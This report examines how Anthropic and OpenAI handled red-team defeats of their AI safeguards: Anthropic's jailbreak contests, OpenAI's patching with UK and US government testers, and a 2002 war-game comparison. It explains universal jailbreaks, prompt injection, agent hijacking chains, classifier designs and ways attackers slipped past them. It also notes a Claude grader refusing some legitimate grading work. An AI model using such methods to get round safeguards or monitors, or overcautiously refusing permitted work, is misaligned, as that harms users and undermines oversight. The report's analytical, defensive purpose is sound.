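# What organizations do when red teams defeat AI safeguards

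## Safeguards, red teams and what counts as a decisive defeat

Companies that develop large AI models try to stop those models from helping people do serious harm, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a bank's computers. Safeguards are all the measures they use to do this, including training that makes a model refuse, software that watches conversations, account bans, and limits on who can use which features. To learn whether the safeguards work, companies hire or invite people to attack them. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military war games, in which the red side plays the enemy.

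Red teams often defeat AI safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, that its testers got past the safeguards of every system they had tried. There are exceptions elsewhere. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a newer version of the defences Anthropic built for its Claude models, reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks without the attackers fully succeeding. But defeats are common enough that developers need some idea of how to respond, and their responses have varied widely.

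### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a stranger asks a public chatbot to troubleshoot an experiment with a dangerous respiratory virus. The first obstacle is refusal training, in which the developer uses example conversations to train the model to turn down requests like this one while still answering ordinary biology questions. This training usually stops a plain request, but it is less effective against someone who disguises the request or works up to it over a long conversation.

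The next safeguard is a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests, replies or the model's internal activity and can block a response. It must be fast because it checks every message from every user, so developers often give it a simple task. In the stack that OpenAI describes for its model GPT-5.6, the fast classifier only identifies conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Those conversations go to a slower monitor, a second model that reasons about what the reply would help someone do and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category.

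The work is split mostly to save computing power, since carefully checking every harmless conversation would waste it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar two-stage system, in which the first stage reads signals inside the model as it writes. The system cut computing overhead more than fortyfold compared with a single classifier that reads whole exchanges.

The last layer deals with users rather than individual messages. If a user's requests repeatedly trigger the monitor, the developer may run an automated review of the account, sometimes followed by a human one. The user may then face stricter blocking or lose the account. Developers also run trusted access programmes, through which vetted users, such as a vaccine laboratory, can get some of the help that the public version blocks.

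All of these layers also produce false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake. A graduate student with a legitimate virus experiment will run into some. Anthropic describes setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably fine, accepting more false positives in exchange for a safety margin. It made that margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models. A developer can usually make a safeguard somewhat more robust by blocking more harmless requests, so a claim that a safeguard blocks nearly all harmful requests means little without its false-positive rate.

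Whether a defeat is decisive also depends on which layers of safeguards the red team faced. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) target the model without the classifiers that surround it in the public product, and OpenAI notes that such tests measure only one layer. An attack that beats the model alone may still fail against the product.

### Terms for attacks and tests

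A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works for one behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests, and the attacker does not have to redesign it for each.

Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone inserts instructions that make a model disobey its legitimate ones. It is direct when the user types the instructions, and indirect when someone hides them in a web page, file or message that the model reads. In a jailbreak the user usually wants the harmful help, but in an indirect injection the user can be the victim. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize their email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward private files to a stranger.

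Every test has a scope, the written rules for which attacks, harms and products count. Many tests also give the red team grey-box access, which is some inside information that ordinary attackers lack, such as the exact wording of the developer's policy or the classifier's decisions in real time. This makes testers faster than outsiders, and a developer can fairly say so after a loss. But a test limits the number of attackers and their time, while anyone can attack a public product for as long as it is on the market.

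Developers report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws within its scope. In a regression test, developers repeat known attacks to check that they no longer work.

### What makes a defeat decisive

Screenshots of chatbots saying vile things are common online, but most do not show a decisive defeat. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's testing, Davies (2025) distinguishes one-off toxic answers from what his team looks for, which is a method that keeps producing accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges that a harmful project needs. He compares such a method to a recipe. The distinction also explains some confusing public evidence. Companies put most of their defensive effort into a few areas, such as biological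 weapons, so a system card can truthfully report strong results there while people online easily get the same model to say something toxic.

OpenAI argues that isolated failures matter less because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and the attacker has to do far more work if each one needs its own jailbreak. As a simplified example, suppose an attack takes 50 steps and a technique works 90 per cent of the time at each step, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 50 without a block is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about one in 200. With a technique that works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance is about 95 per cent. Real attackers can try again after a block, so their odds are better, but each block gives account enforcement another chance to catch them.

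A defeat is therefore decisive mainly when the jailbreak is universal. The effort required also matters. If a specialist can find a universal jailbreak within hours, many people have the means to look for one, but an attack that takes a skilled team months is out of reach for most. The attack also has to leave the model's abilities intact. Some techniques disguise a request so heavily that the answer gets worse, which testers can detect by running the same tasks with and without the jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models under its universal jailbreaks gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

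A developer can usually block the particular attack in a tester's report. But if the testers expect to find another like it soon, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.6, the defeat is evidence about the whole design. Davies expects this pattern to continue for some time, because in two years of testing his team's attacks grew more sophisticated whenever the defences did.

Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts a jailbreak as universal only if it draws highly detailed answers to all of the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The UK AI Security Institute counts attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. A technique that drew detailed answers to nine out of ten questions could therefore be a defeat by the institute's definition and a successful defence by the paper's. The two groups also tested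 different systems, so the definitions may not explain their different results, but a report of "no universal jailbreak found" is worth checking against the definition it uses.

### What an organization can do next

After a loss, a developer or an evaluator has roughly these options:

- Patch and retest: block the attack, then repeat it and variations on it.
- Change the rules: alter what attackers may do, or what counts as a win, in the next round.
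- Narrow the scope: rule a class of attack, harm or product out of the test or bounty.
- Regrade the severity: keep the finding but rate it as more or less serious than before.
- Accept the risk: release the model, or leave it running, with a weakness the developer knows about.
- Restrict access: keep the risky capability for vetted users.
- Delay or withdraw the model.
- Withhold the result: keep the finding, or its details, from the public.
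- Do nothing.

Organizations often combine them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a delayed release, regression tests on old jailbreaks, restricted access to advanced cybersecurity functions and work with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, all before one launch. (What prompted the delay was the model's growing skill at hacking, not a red team's victory.)

None of the options is dishonest in itself, even those that sound bad. Withholding a result can protect a company from embarrassment, but publishing a working attack before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. Narrowing a bounty can be an evasion, or it can keep staff from being overwhelmed by reports of minor failures, such as rude jokes.

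### Millennium Challenge 2002

The same choices came up before modern AI, in Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million US military event ordered by Congress. It combined a computer war game with live troops to try out new ideas about fast, high-technology warfare. Gen. Buck Kernan, whose Joint Forces Command ran it, declared beforehand that the red side could win. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), red did so almost at once. Its commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives and sank 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes. Kernan told the controllers to refloat the virtual ships. The controllers later forbade red to shoot at incoming transport aircraft, ordered it to put its air defences out in the open and refused to let it use chemical weapons. Van Riper gave up his command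 after six days, and blue, the American side, went on to achieve most of its objectives. In the press briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan argued that the event was an experiment to try out concepts, which needs more control than an exercise, and that he had the transport planes for only 36 hours. He also said the fleet had been where the navy would never fight, because the real ships had to keep to training lanes near the coast and the simulation put the virtual ships there too, in plain view of the enemy and with some of their defences switched off.

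Much of this is fair. Thousands of troops had given up their normal training to take part, and their landing could not go ahead without a fleet. Zenko, who was critical of how the command ran the event, defended the refloating on those grounds to Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* traces the fault to the earlier decision to mix a war game, an experiment and a real-world exercise, which leaves too many variables to analyse any of them properly.

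But the controllers had an example of a better way to correct a flawed test. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) describes how a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare scored the attack. When it emerged that a fault in the simulation had prevented blue's missiles from shooting down red's air-launched ones, he struck out every hit by an air-launched missile and counted again, which restored one ship. The controllers ruled that red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship. By Van Riper's account, they worked backwards from the smallest number of ships that blue needed to carry on. Van Riper was hardly a neutral witness, and the recount does not address Kernan's point about where the fleet was. Still, the officer's correction was better because it estimated what the attack would have done without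 a known error, while the controllers were working out what the timetable needed.

Refloating a sunk fleet so that paratroopers can practise does harm only if people later make claims that ignore the sinking. According to Zenko, senior officials told the press that the event had validated every major concept. Kernan was more careful, and said at his briefing that two of the four main concepts were not ready. The command conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that red's freedom was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Van Riper concluded that the event might be acceptable as training but had not tested the concepts. The Defense Department kept his report secret until 2024.

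An AI developer that has lost to its red team can be in Kernan's position. It may have found a real fault in the test, or it may want the winning attack to stop counting, and in both cases outsiders see a new set of rules. Judging by the war game, whether the change is sound or hides the loss depends a good deal on whether it corrects a fault that someone can name, and on whether people who read about the later success can still find out about the defeat.

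## Anthropic's public jailbreak contest of February 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of its Claude model protected by safeguards online for a week and invited the public to extract chemical-weapons information from it. Four entrants passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. An earlier contest with invited attackers had produced no winner. Anthropic published the rules, the results and many of its own mistakes, so outsiders can check how much each result depended on the safeguard and how much on the rules.

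### From a written list to a classifier

The safeguard was a pair of classifiers. Anthropic's researchers start from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content they allow and forbid. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. A version of Claude without refusal training generates many questions and answers in every category on the list. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's prompt. The other checks the reply as the model writes it, continually estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and cuts it off once the estimate passes a threshold.

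The allowed half of the list matters because, without examples of innocent chemistry, a classifier has trouble telling a weapons question from homework, and its developers must either block both or let both through. Adding the examples generated from the allowed list improved robustness by more than 40 per cent. The researchers can also respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new examples, which is much quicker than collecting them by hand.

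### The invited contest of 2024

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system the company had not yet released. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

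About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, mostly based on written answers that another Claude model had graded for effort, skill and ethics. Of these, 183 actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a range of about 3,200 to 7,400, which is why Anthropic usually says "more than 3,000". Participants had to find one technique that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, so partial successes also earned money. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

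To grade the answers attackers obtained, the researchers first put each question to a model without safeguards and had a language model turn the resulting answers into a marking scheme of key facts. Another model then marked each attacker's answer against the scheme. An answer passed if it earned at least half the marks of a typical answer from the model without safeguards. For most of the contest, attackers could see which of their answers had passed and try again.

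None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on at least seven. Those nine arguably came close to the paper's definition of a universal jailbreak, which is one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five.

The researchers who built the defence also argue that many of the attacks that passed did not really defeat it. Some attackers had replaced the forbidden question with a bland one about general laboratory methods, and others had drawn out extremely long answers that earned marks for their length. In the researchers' view, the marking was the weakest part of the set-up. The sample answers in the paper support this, since they read like generic textbook procedure, but the researchers were judging attacks on their own defence.

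### Why Anthropic rebuilt a system nobody had beaten

The prototype was too strict to sell because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. It was also expensive to run, because each classifier was built from the same large model it guarded.

For the reworked version, the researchers used a smaller model, lengthened the allowed list and reset the thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of Claude alone, and it used 23.7 per cent more computing power. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

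The fall in refusals from 44 per cent of traffic to 0.38 per cent somewhat overstates the engineering improvement, because the prototype covered four kinds of weapon and the reworked version covered only chemical ones. When the team applied the improved method to all four, the classifiers refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic, which is still far below 44 per cent but more than four times the headline figure. People with real chemistry questions also fared worse than the average user, as the chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 26 per cent of a set of very hard chemistry questions.

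A more serious gap was that people had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which Anthropic could not use, while the version it might be able to use had passed only automated tests. Anthropic did not specify in its post which version guarded the public demo, but the demo, like the reworked classifiers, dealt only with chemical weapons.

### A week in public

The demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. It was open to anyone and had eight questions, arranged as levels. In its post, Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The number of people who passed the first level was also 339, so the participant count apparently leaves out everyone who didn't pass it.

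VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that, on the contest's first day, a bug in the interface let people move up through the levels without jailbreaking anything. One of them was Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker. TestingCatalog's *Claude AI's new safeguard* (2025) includes its own post from that day claiming to have passed all eight levels, without saying how. Anthropic's tally lists no full passes in the first five days, so Anthropic evidently did not count people who had advanced through the bug. Excluding them seems right, because the model had not told them anything harmful.

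In the 2024 contest, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that a programming error had let up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, reach the user after the classifier had flagged the reply. The researchers disclosed the error and did not count the report. That was correct if the aim was to learn whether the classifier could recognise harmful text, but a real attacker would still have had the text, whichever component had failed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later listed reliable infrastructure as a security requirement because its researchers had found that ordinary bugs can work as jailbreaks.

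The other early complaint was that the demo opened without prizes. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a critic who accused Anthropic of "having the community do your work for you with no reward". On 5 February, two days into the demo, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. This changed the rules mid-test, though the change could only help the attackers.

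The first full pass came on the sixth day. The Decoder (2025) reported the announcement by Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, who added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the time the demo closed, three more entrants had got through, and Anthropic then had to decide which of the four had won what:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, had a universal jailbreak.
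- Hunter Senft-Grupp had a borderline one. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and on the last question he had to feed in parts of the answer himself.
- Valen Tagliabue, the first to finish, and Andres Aldana had detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

HackerOne, which helped run the contest, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that these last two had used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid all four a total of $55,000, although its rules had promised only $30,000.

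The grading was also flawed. Claude graded the submissions and sometimes refused to grade one, presumably because they were about chemical weapons. It refused about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent on the fourth question. Most affected participants ran the grader again. Anthropic later calculated that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 per cent of submissions. It also re-graded the work of the two people who had stopped one level short of the end, and the number of winners stayed at four.

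### The case for counting only universal jailbreaks

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak in its 2024 contest, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps.

Anthropic replies, in effect, that it worries mainly about novices, who need detailed help at nearly every step of making a weapon and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical 50-step process. They assume that a novice has a 95 per cent chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50 per cent chance with a half-detailed one. Their best attacker got full detail on six out of ten questions across all reports, so they assume full detail on 60 per cent of the steps and half detail on the rest. The novice's chance of finishing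 then falls from about 8 per cent with an unguarded model to about two in a million.

The calculation depends heavily on the novice getting only one try at each step, and the researchers concede that real people can recover from a bad answer by asking again. It also has little bearing on a trained chemist who is stuck on two or three points and doesn't need help with the other 47. Willison is right about that attacker, who may need only a partial jailbreak.

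A better argument for treating the four winners differently is that a universal jailbreak will probably also work on a ninth question, which nobody has prepared for. Eight separate jailbreaks still reveal the answers to the original eight questions.

Anthropic kept to its view, and in later rounds it raised the top prize to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal attacks and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions.

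### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic concluded from the demo that the classifiers could help reduce the risk, "especially if combined with other methods". It argued that the demo had been easier for attackers than real life. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good, while a criminal could find out only by trying it in a laboratory. Anthropic had also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could investigate suspicious accounts and block new attacks as they appeared. Both points are fair, but a live product is also exposed for much longer than a week.

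Anthropic said it would use the winning methods to improve the system, and the company kept paying people to attack it. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only round that ended in May 2025 and was immediately followed by another on the newly released Claude Opus 4.

The original design did worse in these tests than in the demo. Against a later implementation of the two separate classifiers, attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimate. The paper reports these four, but *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, omits them and mentions only one other universal jailbreak of the first generation.

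Some successful attacks used a weakness that had already shown up in the demo. If an attacker gets the model to use a harmless word for a dangerous chemical, a classifier that sees only the reply may miss the danger. The researchers therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then added a first-stage classifier that needed less compute, and later replaced it with a probe, which reads the model's internal signals. In the table, a serious break is an attack that drew answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on at least six of the eight questions.

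| System | Serious breaks | Attack queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are large and fairly certain. Anthropic puts the extra computing cost of the final system at about 1 per cent, against 23.7 for the version of early 2025. (Its claim of an 87 per cent drop in refusals uses the old 0.38 figure as the baseline. Compared with the first row of the table, the drop is about a third.)

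The evidence on robustness is weaker than it appears in the table because there were so few breaks. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 1.7 serious breaks on average, and one or none would occur by chance nearly half the time. Even at the original pair's rate, one or none would occur about one time in nine. The rows are also harder to compare because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. The new rules were hardly designed to favour the defence, since Anthropic also gave the attackers sample questions and marking schemes at the same time, which should have made their job easier.

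### When nobody wins

A contest can end without a winner because the safeguard is strong or because the people who could break it did not enter. The two-stage system is a clear example of the second. In more than half a million queries, no one in the bounty found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all the bounty's questions. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* discloses in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers in 2026.

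The choice of questions also affects the result. In the 2024 contest, more than 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest question, and only four did for the hardest. If winning requires an answer to every question, one or two hard ones can keep everybody from winning, even if the rest are easy. Sharma and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing questions that someone building a weapon would need answered, but this makes the verdict depend on a few choices by the company under test. That dependence is relevant to later announcements too. Willison noticed in 2026 that Anthropic was still reporting no universal jailbreak, by then for its Claude Mythos model.

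The result does not carry over to other harms. The classifiers in the 2025 paper screened only for chemical-weapons content, and their list of content to let through included hacking into hospitals and making counterfeit money. Anthropic left it to Claude's refusal training to block those requests, but on its own that training had stopped only 14 per cent of the machine-written attacks.

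## OpenAI and government testers: patching, retesting and a fix that could not be checked

OpenAI gave government testers inside knowledge of its safeguards, which the volunteers in Anthropic's contest mostly lacked, then fixed the weaknesses they found and let them try again. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the safeguards that OpenAI was building to stop ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 from helping anyone make a biological weapon. OpenAI says this made the safeguards considerably stronger.

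In April 2026 AISI tested a different set of OpenAI safeguards, meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks, and broke them in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the changes worked, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

### Attack, patch, attack again

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, browses websites and carries out long tasks for its user. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but decided to treat it as if it could. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, this was the first time OpenAI had called a system safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. A weakness in the safeguards therefore mattered more than it had for earlier models.

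AISI's testers had far more to work with than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave them:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of its models without some of their guardrails
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block a reply
- the option of having some safeguards switched off, account bans among them, so that they could probe the others separately

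Seeing the monitor's reasoning probably helped AISI a great deal, because an attacker normally learns only that the system blocked a reply, not why. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short statement from the same day, confirms that the access was deep and included non-public tools.

The first attacks were on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's system card for the product, reports that AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of attacking and patching, and that all seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. If the four rounds fell between May and the July launch, each took about two or three weeks. OpenAI patched all seven, but when it published the card it had not yet sent AISI the updated system for further testing, so ChatGPT agent apparently launched before AISI had attacked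 the fully patched version.

Testing continued, with roughly weekly meetings, through the release of GPT-5 in August. By then AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by re-engineering the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. One group of flaws let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering any moderation. A better classifier would not fix these flaws, because the material never reached it, and testing only the model or only the classifier would not reveal them. OpenAI fixed them by changing the product's configuration.

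OpenAI also improved the monitor using a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against it, some by hand and some with automated tools. It used the set to measure the improvement too, but doesn't say whether it reserved some of the jailbreaks for that purpose. If it didn't, the monitor would have scored better on that set than it would on new attacks.

Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested the monitor on a deliberately difficult set of conversations: jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and borderline cases labelled by biologists. The monitor caught 84 per cent of what it should have flagged, and about a third of what it did flag was acceptable. An attacker would also have had to overcome the model's own refusals, so the 16 per cent that the monitor missed is not the share of attacks that would have succeeded.

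OpenAI also recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who sent in 179 submissions. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI reports that it either patched each one or decided on review that the content was allowed. It doesn't say how many it patched, which matters because only the patches changed the safeguards. FAR.AI, a research organization, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let an attacker past some layers of protection but not all. It warned that the design relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated the monitoring might defeat the whole system. It also thought ChatGPT agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

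### How much harder the attacks became

According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and they set off many moderation flags in the process. AISI linked its readers to OpenAI's post on the day it appeared, so it presumably agreed with this summary. The improvement also fits a wider trend described by Davies, in which the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. However, OpenAI's post doesn't include such times for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5, so it is hard to judge how much the four months of work improved their safeguards.

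The flags matter to OpenAI's case because they can lead to account bans. OpenAI expects that someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would have to question the model for weeks or months, and it argues that such a person would lose the account long before finishing. To test this, it ran two days of its red teamers' traffic through the normal enforcement process. The process sent every tester active on those days to human review, and OpenAI's staff banned them all.

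ailabwatch doubted that bans would do much, since a banned user can open another account. OpenAI has measures against people who return under new accounts, but it doesn't describe how well they work. There is a further difficulty, which is that AISI set off all those flags while it was developing its attacks. Someone who receives a finished jailbreak from a friend may set off far fewer. OpenAI's main protection in that case is speed: it watches social media and its own traffic for new jailbreaks, pays invited researchers to report them, and has a team that patches whatever turns up.

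In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after launch. It judged the risk small enough because finding one would be difficult, bans would hinder attempts and it could respond quickly. After GPT-5 came out, SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it. Those claims have little bearing on AISI's work unless the jailbreaks also got past the biological safeguards, and nothing in SC Media's report shows that they did.

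### Two flaws that OpenAI fixed in a day

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that works with AI developers on security, tested ChatGPT agent for a different danger, that an outsider could make the agent act against its own user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product.

CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent, using the agent itself to help find them. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites they were logged in to. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the full chain worked about half the time. OpenAI reports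 that CAISI notified it immediately and that it fixed the problem within one business day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a notice from CAISI's parent agency, refers readers to OpenAI's post for the "concrete security improvements" and adds no technical detail.

OpenAI's one-day fix doesn't show that it could fix a jailbreak as quickly. Two of the links in CAISI's chain were ordinary software flaws. An engineer can usually find and correct such a flaw and be fairly sure it is gone, and breaking one link is enough to stop the whole chain. A jailbreak exploits how a model or classifier responds to language, and many other wordings may produce the same response. OpenAI has not said which part of the chain it fixed, so it is unclear whether hijacking the agent became any harder.

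### Six hours with GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 was much better at hacking than OpenAI's earlier models. In AISI's tests, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions two earlier OpenAI models for comparison, neither of which had completed it.

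The safeguards had the same two-stage design as the biological ones. OpenAI had extended them, in particular to stop ordinary users from getting help with large-scale searches for software weaknesses or with linking several weaknesses into one working attack. Vetted users could still get this help through a trusted access programme.

AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, and it kept working when the model acted as an agent over many turns. This weakens OpenAI's argument that isolated failures matter less because serious cyberattacks are long, since a jailbreak that lasts through a long agentic task is not an isolated failure.

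OpenAI then made "several updates to the safeguard stack", which it doesn't describe. It gave AISI a version to test, but that version had what OpenAI calls a configuration issue, so AISI could not verify how well the final set-up worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI gave the same account. OpenAI doesn't say in the card what the issue was or how long before the release anyone noticed it. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this gap in the card, which it published on 23 April 2026, because nobody would have remarked on a vaguer sentence about working with the British government.

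The next paragraph of the card sounds much more reassuring. OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its campaigns with other outside red teams. It also reports that expert attackers in biology had got the model itself to fail, but that the final safeguards blocked the serious jailbreaks they had found.

### What a blocked attack shows

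OpenAI's reassuring result comes from a regression test, which repeats old attacks. AISI could not make a fresh attack on the patched system, in which testers look for any way in, including new ones.

A regression test is most informative when an old jailbreak still works, because that shows the fix has failed. The test is also easy to repeat, so a developer can run it after every change and catch a safeguard that somebody has switched off by accident. If the old jailbreak no longer works, the developer has learned only that this jailbreak, and perhaps similar ones, are blocked. Trying a fresh attack gives the developer an idea of how much work the next jailbreak will take, which is what a new attacker cares about.

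A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a safeguard has 100 weaknesses, all equally hard to find, and a team takes six hours on average to find the first one. The developer fixes that one and passes the regression test perfectly. There are now 99 left, and the team will need about six hours and four minutes to find the next. If there were only two weaknesses to begin with, fixing one doubles the time to 12 hours. The regression test gives the same perfect score in both cases. (A good patch often closes a whole family of weaknesses, so the real gain may be much larger than four minutes, but the regression test can't measure that either.)

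Testers could have distinguished these cases fairly quickly by attacking the system again. If the patch had made no difference and their hourly chance of success was unchanged, they would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of working for 18 hours without finding a jailbreak. Failing for that long would therefore have been decent evidence that the patch had helped, though not proof, because the six-hour figure comes from a single attack and AISI may have been lucky. If the true average was 20 hours, a team would go 18 hours without success about 40 per cent of the time, even if the patch had done nothing. Still, a few days of testing would have been much more useful than none.

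The two results in the GPT-5.5 card are therefore compatible, because OpenAI tried old attacks on the final configuration and AISI tried a new attack on an earlier one. The card contains no report of anyone trying a new attack on the final configuration. OpenAI's outside red teams may have done so, since OpenAI used them to compare successive configurations, but OpenAI describes that work as confirming better resistance to jailbreak strategies it had already seen.

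The statement about blocked jailbreaks covers only "these campaigns", which OpenAI describes separately from AISI's testing, so it doesn't cover the jailbreak that took six hours. OpenAI may well have rerun that jailbreak itself, since it would have needed only AISI's notes and an hour or two, but it doesn't say so in the card. The statement also leaves out any jailbreak that OpenAI had rated below high severity or had not verified.

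### The argument over the release

The sharpest criticism came the next day in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), by Shakeel Hashim. He contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which was then withholding its Mythos model, similarly good at hacking, from the public. OpenAI was relying on its safeguards instead, and AISI, the one government body that had tried to check them, had been unable to finish. "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word," Hashim wrote. He conceded that the updated safeguards might hold, and that monitoring and account bans gave some protection if they didn't. He objected mainly that AISI can test a model only if the company lets it, and that the company can release the model whatever AISI finds or fails to find. He thought no developer should have that choice, and that Anthropic could have made the same one.

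The blogger thezvi argued in *GPT 5.5* that if AISI could break through in six hours, someone equally skilled could probably break the repaired version in "modestly more than six hours". He also noted that OpenAI had blocked only the biological jailbreaks that somebody had found. A year earlier, ailabwatch had argued about ChatGPT agent that once OpenAI has fixed every flaw its testers reported, outsiders no longer know how hard it is to find one. But thezvi thought the safeguards had some use, because making an attack annoying enough stops most people most of the time, and he expected GPT-5.5 to pose no big new risks.

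Neither OpenAI nor AISI appears to have answered the critics directly, so OpenAI's position has to be drawn mostly from the card. There, OpenAI cites account reviews as a further layer of protection if a jailbreak gets through, and reports that its internal safety advisory group judged the safeguards sufficient. It also found that GPT-5.5 fell short of its highest danger level for hacking, because the model could not produce a working critical-severity attack on any of the well-defended software projects in its tests. About the failed check, OpenAI says only that it "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards".

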